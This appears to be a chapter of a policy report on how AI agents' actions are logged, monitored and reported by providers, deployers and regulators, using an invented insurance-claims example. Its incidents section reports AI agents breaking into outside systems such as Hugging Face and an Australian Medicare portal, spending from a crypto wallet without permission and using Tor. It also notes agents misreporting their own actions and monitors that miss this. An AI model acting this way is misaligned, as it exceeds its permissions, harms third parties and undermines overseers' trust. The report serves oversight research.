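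A scheduled job sends an instruction that looks newly typed, though an employee may have written it months earlier and since left the company. A job that runs every ten minutes sends the same instruction 144 times a day. The provider can guess from the timing that no person is present, but it loses the useful evidence that people give when they complain, rephrase a request or give up.

Deployers also shorten results to save tokens. If a database export produces 40,000 lines and the software forwards only the last 100, a warning on line 312 reaches neither the model nor the provider. Software may also replace old steps in the agent's history with a summary. A classifier run on a later request then has only the summary of those steps, which could omit an important one.

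How the deployer's software handles this history also affects what a provider can do about a misbehaving agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions for signs that they have misread their instructions, for example before a destructive change. Coverage depends on how the deployer connects:

- If the software uses the Responses API and one of three mechanisms that preserve the conversation, OpenAI can recognise later requests as a continuation and block them.
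- If it uses the Responses API without any of these mechanisms, OpenAI can send alerts but doesn't stop the conversation automatically.
- If it uses the older Chat Completions API, this system doesn't cover the agent at all, though other safety checks still apply.

Two agents that do the same work can get quite different supervision because their programmers chose different interfaces. The checks also run after the fact, so an agent may have deleted records before OpenAI's system notices anything. An alert can show that OpenAI registered a block, but not that the agent stopped. OpenAI therefore asks the customer to compare what the agent did with what it should have done.

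### Anthropic's million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied single tool calls from thousands of API customers, because Anthropic cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same job. To study whole jobs, it used Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish because it built the product.

The API sample contained 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls. Claude read each call with its context, including the conversation up to that moment, and rated its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. The main findings were:

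- 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer.
- Nearly half concerned software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

People appeared to be less involved in more complex tasks. Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex.

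The cluster with the highest average risk score, 6.0, consisted of calls that hid code for stealing API keys inside ordinary-looking software features. Anthropic believes many calls like these came from security tests, but it can't be sure. It also couldn't determine whether the cryptocurrency trades Claude ordered took place, because a trade on a practice account can produce the same text as a trade with real money.

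In the Claude Code data, the median turn, meaning the time Claude works before it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived. Newer users let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. The data are consistent with that, though experienced users may also have harder tasks that need more correction. Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

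Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's labels in the API half are guesses from context, and that hand checks showed Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. For instance, a message that an agent is moderating contains a person's words, although that person isn't supervising the agent. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound. That seems a little too confident, because it also says that an employee may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it. Missing these reviews makes the estimates too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

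The study also covers only one provider over a few months, and it drops small clusters, as the company's other studies do.

### From single calls to whole tasks

The 0.8% figure sounds reassuring, but it says little about how many jobs include an irreversible action. Suppose every job takes 250 tool calls. At 0.8%, the average job includes two irreversible calls. If irreversible calls fall at random, the share of jobs with at least one is

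1 − (1 − 0.008)²⁵⁰ ≈ 87%

The emails are probably not spread randomly across jobs. The share of jobs that send email could be 100%, if every job ends by sending two, or as low as 0.8%, if a few jobs do nothing else. The published number is consistent with both cases and with a random spread, and only a sample of whole jobs could distinguish them.

Long jobs are also overrepresented in a sample of calls because they make more of them, as the billing repair did compared with the egg question. Anthropic acknowledges this. Software could therefore make up a very small share of the jobs people give to agents, even though nearly half of the sampled tool calls concern it.

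Failures are even harder to find this way. Suppose the claims agent decides at its third call that any two claims from one address are duplicates. Each later deletion follows correctly from that rule, so a reviewer who checked only whether a call matched the agent's plan would find nothing wrong. At call 241 the payment system returns an error about a missing claim, and the agent ignores it. A sampled call includes the conversation so far, so any of the last ten calls would reveal the problem, but a call chosen at random from this job has only a 4% chance of being one of them. If the first sign of trouble comes after the job ends, such as when someone phones three weeks later, no sampled call would reveal it.

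Counting failed calls can also understate how often agents succeed, because they often run a command, get an error, correct it and finish the job.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) avoids much of this by assessing whole sessions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions after each prompt. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

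The measured success rate in this study depends heavily on the standard of evidence. A session counts as a "verified" success only if the record contains solid evidence, such as a passing test, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. Among sessions by apparent novices, 15% met that standard, while 77% reached at least partial success under a looser definition. For users with intermediate skill or better, the figures were 28–33% and 91–92%. Managers had the highest verified success rate in coding sessions, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may direct agents well, or may be more likely to write that they got what they wanted.

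Even with the whole session, Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone later used the code. The study also excludes non-interactive use, which the company calls "a substantial share of activity". An overnight job like the insurer's would therefore be missing from it, and could appear in the earlier API sample only as scattered calls.

### Who noticed the 2026 incidents, and when

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had entered or changed other people's systems. These cases are a rare test of how quickly a provider notices such a problem, because most happened during the developers' own training runs and evaluations. The developers had much fuller records of these runs than a provider normally has of a customer's agent, often including the model's written reasoning.

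The table's dates for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from government emails. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) covers the cryptocurrency wallet, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) covers most of the wiki case.

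| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When the developer told those affected or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From 10 July | Hugging Face reported it publicly on 16 July; OpenAI's alert came on 19 July | By 21 July |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | Under way by 19 June | The wiki's administrator by 19 June; outside researchers published a report on 4 September | 5 September |
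| OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare data portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review, by 12 August | 10 September |
| OpenAI agent spends from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | OpenAI, in September | October |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Before 30 July | Anthropic, in a review that began after 21 July | By 30 July |

A developer's automated alarm was not the first sign of a problem in any of these five cases. In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the team's findings were. The alarm on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

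The Medicare agent was given the harmless task of researching medical spending. When it couldn't get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into the statistics portal of another, Services Australia. OpenAI found the episode in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It took up to 54 days to find and document the episode, and another 29 to tell the agency. Its email went unread for about 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the prime minister criticised the company's response.

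Forlini found that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. Another model graded the agent's answers but didn't consistently flag the behaviour, and even marked some of the answers correct. Automated review can evidently miss misbehaviour even when it has access to much of the evidence.

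The wiki case depended most on outsiders. Researchers found about 17,000 posts by agents on a software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, which was true but is a weak explanation for its silence. Later that month, OpenAI began publishing reports under a disclosure framework.

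Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude entered real organisations' systems. The company found them by searching past transcripts, which it did only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The search covered more than 141,000 transcripts, and two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The text alone was a poor guide to whether the actions were real, as it was in Anthropic's study of API calls, where the company suspected that many alarming actions were tests.

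The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI says the institute identified 19 events in its tests, and that two of those events involved an OpenAI model. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

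These cases can't show how often customers' agents misbehave, because many of the models were running with reduced safeguards, some were never meant for release, and several had instructions to attack something. The delays are more informative. If a customer's agent had breached the Medicare portal through an ordinary API account on 19 June, OpenAI would normally have deleted the text around 19 July, more than three weeks before the date by which its review had documented the real breach. For a ZDR customer, OpenAI would have had no text to review even the next day.

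A customer's own staff might notice sooner, since the results affect them. But delays are known only for incidents that somebody eventually found. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, bases its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mostly on companies' public reports, and warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

### Agent identifiers and activity records

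Well before these incidents, researchers had proposed ways to make agents easier to observe. GovAI's *Visibility into AI Agents*, which summarises a 2024 proposal from the AI governance research group, recommends identifiers so that other parties know they are dealing with an agent, real-time monitoring to catch misbehaviour that a user might miss, and logs of what the agent did.

Monitoring is most advanced at the large developers. OpenAI, for example, has a system for stopping agents, though its checks lag behind the agent's actions. Identifiers exist in a weaker form. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that researchers in the wiki case found visits from internet addresses associated with OpenAI and traffic from ChatGPT-User, the company's service for fetching web pages. These clues helped them link the posts to OpenAI without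 the company's help.

But the same agents posted about using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A label works only while the agent uses the channel that attaches it, so identifiers are least reliable for agents that have escaped their restrictions. A cryptographic signature would stop someone from forging another company's label, but it couldn't force an agent to carry one. If websites block or charge agents that identify themselves, deployers have a reason to send unlabeled ones. A permanent identifier could also let every site an agent visits build a profile of the person who sent it.

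Activity records have fewer of these problems because the agent doesn't have to show them to strangers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what information developers and deployers should keep for investigators. It emphasizes agents' tools and written reasoning because either can help explain a failure. In one example, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. The original request would explain little about how that happened.

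Much of the software needed to keep such records now exists. OpenTelemetry, a shared standard for software monitoring, has conventions for recording models, agents and tool calls. Commercial products such as LangSmith and Datadog record each call with its inputs, outputs, token counts and timing. These records normally belong to the deployer.

A log can also be wrong if the agent writes it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reported searching in Montreal when its tool call named Ashburn. In the paper's design, the agent writes down what it did and why, while separate programs log its tool messages, shell commands and file changes in a place that the agent can read but can't alter. After each session, a script compares the two records and scores how well they match from 0 to 1. The script can detect actions that the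 agent hid or invented.

The comparison can't confirm the agent's reasons, as Vispute and Kadam acknowledge, because an agent can give a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its choice. Their evidence so far comes from a preliminary deployment at Oracle, so it isn't clear how well the method would work elsewhere. The method also wouldn't have prevented the deletion of claim 4471. The agent reported deleting the claim, and the independent log would match that report, so the job would get a perfect score.

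The easiest improvement for the provider would probably be to have the deployer's software attach the same job number to every request in a task. Anthropic calls for privacy-preserving ways to link requests into sessions, and suggests that companies develop them together. With job numbers, it could have reported what share of jobs included an irreversible action, which it can't work out from a sample of single calls. Some customers would object that linked requests reveal more about their business than scattered ones. For jobs split among several companies' models, a shared number would help only if the providers compared their records, which would show each provider what the customer buys from its competitors.

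## Deployers' logs: a safety record that is not shared

When the couple with the two hail-damaged cars phone the insurance company, the insurer may be able to reconstruct the whole mistake, while everyone else has at most part of the record. The insurer's tracing software may have saved every step of the overnight job that deleted claim 4471. Its call centre has a note of the complaint, and its payments system shows what the couple received. An employee restores the claim by hand, which leaves another record. If the model provider's systems raised an alert that night, the insurer may have that too.

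Records like these could show how often agents make costly mistakes and how long people take to notice. They would be much more useful if companies pooled them. Suppose an agent makes this mistake in one job out of 10,000, and 500 insurers each run 1,000 jobs a month. Each insurer would see about one case every ten months and might well treat it as a fluke. Together they would see about 50 a month, enough to notice that the cases all involve two vehicles at one address.

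### How a deployer records what its agent did

Most of the detail comes from tracing software. Each time the agent calls the model or a tool, the software writes a record called a span, with start and end times and the numbers of the job and of the step that led to the call. The spans from one job, put in order, form a trace. Under the AI conventions of OpenTelemetry, the shared monitoring standard, tools should not record prompts and answers unless the deployer opts in, so a trace may contain no text. An insurer using default settings might know that its agent made 250 calls and how long each one took, but have no record of what the agent wrote.

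Administrators of business chat plans can export audit logs of who signed in or changed a setting, and on some plans they can also export the conversations. Pogorelec reports that provider alerts, such as those from Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can go into the security team's own alarm software.

Complaints and corrections are usually stored outside these systems. The call centre files the couple's complaint under a policy number, while the trace has a job number, so somebody has to connect the two through the claim number before the trace is deleted. If the insurer keeps traces for 14 days and the couple phone after 21, the most useful part of the record is already gone.

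If someone did connect everything, the record of the deletion might look like this invented example.

| Field | Entry | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Job and step | Nightly job 88213, call 112 of 250 | Insurer |
| Versions | Model name; agent version 2.4; instructions version 7 | Insurer; provider knows the model |
| Authority | Scheduled by the claims team; may delete without approval | Insurer |
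| Agent's stated reason | Same date and address as claim 4470, so a duplicate | Insurer; provider while it keeps the text |
| Evidence available | Date, address and amount, but no vehicle registration | Insurer; provider while it keeps the text |
| Tool call and result | Delete claim 4471; 1 record deleted | Insurer; provider while it keeps the text |
| Provider alert | None | Insurer and provider |
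| Complaint | Couple phoned on day 21 | Insurer |
| Correction | Claims handler restored the record on day 22 | Insurer |
| Outcome | Second payment 24 days late | Insurer |
| Cause | Agent decided at call 3 that one address means one claim | Insurer, if anyone investigates |

A programmer could probably repair the agent with just the tool call, the result and the stated reason. A safety researcher would also want the versions, to see whether the fault went away after an update, and the authority, to see whether a human approval step would have caught it. The correction matters most, because without it the trace looks like a success.

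An agent has to record its reason for an action when it acts. Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably recover the reason afterwards, because two runs can make identical tool calls for different reasons. In their example, one agent checks a database's connection because it is working through every layer of the system in order, and another checks it because it recognised an error code. They also want agents to record how confident they were. A company could then see how often its experts disagree with an agent that reports confidence below 0.7, but only if the same record includes the experts' corrections.

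### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on such records, and nearly all of them concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act uses "provider" for whoever puts the finished system on the market or into service under its own name, which may be a software vendor or a deployer that built its own tool. Because the provider need not be the company that runs the model, the table calls it the "system supplier".

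| Rule | Duty | Who reports to whom | What researchers can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | Nobody reports | Nothing |
| Articles 19 and 26 | Suppliers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Nobody reports routinely; authorities can request the supplier's logs | Nothing |
| Article 26 | Deployers monitor the system and report serious incidents | Deployer to supplier, then to the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | Nothing by right |
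| Article 72 | Suppliers collect and analyse data on performance in use | Deployers may pass data to the supplier | Nothing by right |
| Article 73 | Suppliers report serious incidents | Supplier to the authority of the country where it happened | Nothing by right |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models report critical safety incidents | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
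| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | Developer to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office |

Most of the European duties don't apply yet. The law firm Cooley says an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

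The delay's effect on incident reports is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so suppliers might formally already have to report serious incidents. But that duty covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in the delayed part. The duty can have little effect before anyone has to classify a system as high-risk, so authorities seem unlikely to receive many Article 73 reports before December 2027.

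Once the rules apply, an employer that finds its bought-in recruitment software has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin must tell the vendor at once, then the authority. This is a serious incident because it breaches EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also count. The vendor must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. Authorities must protect confidential information in these reports, and the Act doesn't entitle researchers to see them.

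The articles in the table would not apply to the agent that deleted claim 4471, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of car claims. The insurer could delete the agent's logs the next morning without breaking any of those articles.

European rules for the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already apply. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required these companies to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also expand the AI Office's role in enforcement.

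The two American state laws apply only to developers. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury;
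- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Read literally, this would probably not cover the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal, since nobody died or was hurt. The law also exempts the reports from California's public records act, so the public can't request them. Larger developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and those summaries are exempt too. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

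So no rule in the table covers a deployer's ordinary mistakes unless the system is high-risk under European law, and even then deployers only have to report serious mistakes. These laws should help governments find out about disasters, but they weren't designed to produce error rates.

### Why companies keep the records to themselves

A company that wants to share its records has to respect other people's rights. The insurer's claims files contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, which policyholders provided so that it could settle their claims. European data protection law restricts reuse of this data for other purposes. Removing the names may not be enough to protect people, because a description such as "a couple with two hail-damaged cars" may still identify them in a small town. The insurer may also have promised confidentiality to repair shops and other insurers whose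 letters are in the files.

Liability probably deters companies more. If the insurer compiles a list of 300 wrongly deleted claims and keeps using the agent, a lawyer for the next affected claimant would want that list as evidence that the insurer knew about the problem. Companies therefore often have lawyers direct investigations so that legal privilege protects the findings. In American courts, giving a privileged report to an outside researcher usually waives that protection, so the report that best explains a failure may be the one the company has most reason to withhold.

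An insurer's agent instructions may be useful to competitors, and its error rate might interest journalists. Even a careful company has reason to fear being the first to publish. If one insurer reports that its agent wrongly deletes one claim in 10,000 while its rivals publish nothing, customers may conclude that this insurer is more dangerous than the others.

Preparing error records to share also takes time. Suppose that connecting a complaint to its trace, removing personal details and writing down the cause takes 40 minutes per error. A company with 300 errors a year would need 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. That is manageable, but most of the benefit goes to other companies, so the work is easy to postpone. The results also might not be comparable. One company might record an error whenever a tool call fails and another only when a customer complains, so the first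 would look far worse even if its agent were better.

A company could remove most of the personal data and trade secrets, though not all, by leaving out the text and sharing only the versions, the kind of action, the cause and the delay before anyone noticed. This would do little about liability, since 300 short entries labelled "wrong deletion" are still a list of 300 known errors. Other industries have mostly needed a law or a regulator's promise to deal with liability.

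### How aviation, medicine and security pool their records

American pilots, controllers and mechanics can send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, started a reporting programme in 1975 but soon concluded that people would trust it more if someone else received the reports. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving them in 1976. Its staff remove identifying details and put the reports in a database that anyone can search. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid the penalty if the violation involved no crime or accident.

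AI deployers have no comparable system. Some employees could file such reports; the claims handler who restored claim 4471, for example, knows roughly what happened. But no neutral body collects reports about AI agents as NASA does for aviation, and nobody can offer the insurer or its employee protection in return for reporting. This could change without any new technology, although a government agency can waive only its own penalties, so the couple could still sue.

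Airlines also pool flight-recorder data, with identities removed, through an FAA programme that the nonprofit MITRE helps to run. This is the closest parallel to pooled agent traces, because the data include flights on which nothing went wrong, so analysts can calculate how often problems occur. Pooling works partly because altitude and airspeed mean the same thing at every airline. OpenTelemetry gives agent traces common names for details such as models and token counts, but it doesn't define when a deletion counts as an error.

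Drug companies have less choice about reporting. An American manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days. Doctors and patients can report too, and the agency publishes the data without patients' names. But Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported.

Researchers can nevertheless learn from such incomplete data, because they can compare one drug's reports with those for all other drugs. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

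PRR = (share of this product's reports that mention the problem) / (share of all other products' reports that mention it)

Suppose a similar database for AI had 2,000 reports about one agent, 60 of them about wrongly deleted records, and 20,000 reports about other agents, 200 of them about the same problem. Wrong deletions would make up 3% of the first agent's reports and 1% of the others', so the ratio would be 3. Investigators could use this to decide where to look, without knowing how many jobs the agent had done. It wouldn't mean the agent is three times as dangerous, since its customers might use it for more database work.

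The method depends on knowing which product each report is about. A pill contains the same molecule for decades, but an agent's model, instructions and tools can all change within a month. If the 60 reports were spread evenly over 12 versions, each version would have five, too few to tell which update caused the problem. A report that names only the app may not identify the model. Of the conditions that make drug reporting useful, clear product labels would probably be the easiest for AI companies to meet, because deployers' software already has the version numbers.

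Security teams share information through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which American industries began setting up in the late 1990s. Members mostly exchange facts about attackers, such as the internet addresses they use. Colour labels show who may see each item, and common formats let one company's software read another's warnings. A 2015 American law protects companies from liability for sharing this information, although Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it temporarily.

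Part of the deployers' record would fit into this system now. A bank that receives a provider's alert about a stolen API key can warn other banks much as it would about any other intrusion, because the attacker threatens them all and a warning needn't embarrass anyone. When the agent itself makes a mistake, as with claim 4471, there is no attacker, and a report would embarrass only the company filing it. Companies will therefore probably pool records of misuse by outsiders sooner than records of failures by the models themselves.

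### Developers that deploy their own models

AI developers also run agents inside their own companies to write code and do research. Because they are both provider and deployer, they can keep records of what the model did, what its tools did and how the job turned out. They also have the staff to read those records, since they study their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an appendix on how the company monitors internal use, through automated review afterwards and controls that can block an agent while it works.

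Even a developer can miss incidents in its own logs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's July search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases of Claude entering real systems but missed some transcripts with internet access. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

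METR has tested several ways of reporting on a company's private evidence. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot on the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Readers still can't see the evidence, but they know that the gaps probably don't change the conclusions.

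METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows what such gaps can contain. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely, working only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because its models weren't yet capable of such harm, and less because of its safeguards. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

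That finding matters well beyond one company. Someone who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring and would have had no way to find out. Anthropic may have withheld the examples for reasons other than looking better, since describing what a monitor misses could also help someone evade it, but the effect on readers is the same either way. To its credit, Anthropic removed nothing from the review, though it could have vetoed it or redacted any part.

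The following month, METR had much better access but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and could help its rivals move faster. This is a serious reason, and it goes beyond commercial interest if faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

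It is disputed whether such arrangements are good enough. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk that AI escapes human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check. An accountant can certify a company's books in private because everyone agrees on how to do accounts, but a private verdict from one group of experts is worth less when experts haven't agreed on how to read the evidence. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which supports her point. Still, the October review gave the public important information it would not otherwise have had. Ordinary deployers currently have no evaluator, and having one who can say which conclusion the withheld evidence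 supports would be a lot better.

### What companies tell their shareholders

Many deployers do have to publish annual reports. Company law requires British firms above a certain size to describe their main risks in these reports, so researchers might learn something about AI failures from them without asking permission. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) tried this with 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain, dating from 2020 to early 2026. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work.

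Their software first picked out 24,189 passages that contained terms such as "machine learning" or "chatbot". A Google model then sorted each passage by whether it described a use of AI, a risk, an outside supplier or an actual harm. It also rated how specific the passages on uses, risks and suppliers were. "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" got the lowest rating, because it could appear in any company's report. A passage got the highest rating only if it described a definite problem and what the company was doing about it, for example by naming a budget and a deadline.

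The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports discussed the risk in specific terms. That last figure may be slightly too low, because each report was rated by how most of its risk passages were written, so one detailed paragraph among five vague ones would not have counted. Even so, since 2023 only around 10% of the reports that mention the risk have been specific about it, while the number of reports mentioning it has grown greatly.

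The reports hardly ever mention actual harm. The model found it in only seven, and when Jaworski and Sutton read the passages themselves, just four of those reports described harm that AI had caused, or about one report in 2,500. As Jaworski and Sutton warn, this is not an estimate of how often AI goes wrong in British companies. Companies write annual reports for investors, and an AI mistake has to cost a great deal before it matters to them.

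Some kinds of company are also less likely to disclose AI risk than others. Only 6.4% of reports from companies on AIM, London's lightly regulated market for smaller firms, mentioned AI risk in 2025, compared with 57.8% on the main market. Among data infrastructure companies, 55% of reports described using AI, but only two out of 20 mentioned it as a risk. Only 19.2% of all the 2025 reports named or mentioned an outside AI supplier, so readers usually can't tell whose model a company relies on.

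Jaworski and Sutton offer several explanations for the vagueness, including inexperienced boards and a wish to show regulators that the company is aware of AI. They also suggest that being specific could expose a company to lawsuits or alarm its investors, so vagueness may be the rational choice. These pressures also keep the logs private, and they would affect any report a company writes about itself under its own name.

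Britain's corporate governance code may lead companies to disclose a little more. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards that follow it have to declare whether their most important internal controls worked. A bank whose trading agent lost £200 million would presumably have to report a failure, but an insurer that paid one couple 24 days late would not.

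## Open-weight models on private hardware

The insurance company writes its claim letters with an open-weight model on its own server, so it does the model provider's job as well as the deployer's. The provider records discussed so far, from abuse monitoring logs to token bills, exist because a provider handled a request. No outside provider handles requests to a model on private hardware, so no provider log exists.

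### What leaves the machine

The programmer who repairs the crashing script on a laptop goes through roughly these steps:

1. The programmer picks a model, and a program such as Ollama or llama.cpp downloads its files. Many come from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, whose servers can record the time, the internet address and the software that asked.
2. The program loads the parameters into the laptop's memory. From here on it needs no internet connection.
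3. The programmer pastes in the script. The laptop turns it into tokens, does the calculations and writes the answer.
4. The programmer tests the repaired script. Any log of the session is on the laptop.

The model has to fit into the machine's memory:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB of memory. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits with some loss of accuracy, can cut this to 4 GB, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

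Some programs make other contacts with the outside world:

- On Macs and Windows computers, Ollama downloads updates to itself automatically. Its privacy policy also allows it to collect the app's version, request counts and information about model downloads.
- LM Studio (2026), which makes a similar app, receives anonymised search terms when people look for models. When the app checks for updates, the company receives its version, the operating system and the internet address.
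- llama.cpp can fetch a model straight from Hugging Face. The manual page Debian's *llama-server* lists an "offline" setting that prevents network access and uses the copy already on the disk.
- Companies often use vLLM to serve one model to many users. By default it reports the type of processor, the number of graphics chips and the model's architecture, according to vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection*, but the owner can turn this off.
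- Text Generation Inference, a similar program from Hugging Face, signals every 15 minutes that it is still running. Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics* explains that it does so only inside Docker, a common way of packaging software.

These reports can show that a model is running, but they don't contain the text. Ollama's request counts might be the best measure of use on the list, though its policy doesn't make clear whether they include requests to local models.

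Having Ollama or LM Studio installed doesn't prove that someone runs models locally, because both apps also offer models on remote servers. A user who picks one of those models sends their text to a remote server. Both companies promise not to keep the text, and Ollama users can turn the cloud features off.

Hugging Face's *Local Agents with llama.cpp* explains how to run a coding agent entirely on the user's own hardware. If the agent only edits local files, nobody outside has any record of its work. If it visits a website, the site's owner can record the visit but may not be able to tell which model the agent used.

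### The same models at a hosting company

Many people use open-weight models without running them themselves. A hosting company such as Fireworks runs the model and sells access through an API. Like any other model provider, the host can keep logs, but the model's developer normally receives neither the text nor the logs.

This business has become very large. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. They date the boom to the summer of 2026, when open-weight models became able to do many of the coding and agent tasks people had been paying Anthropic for.

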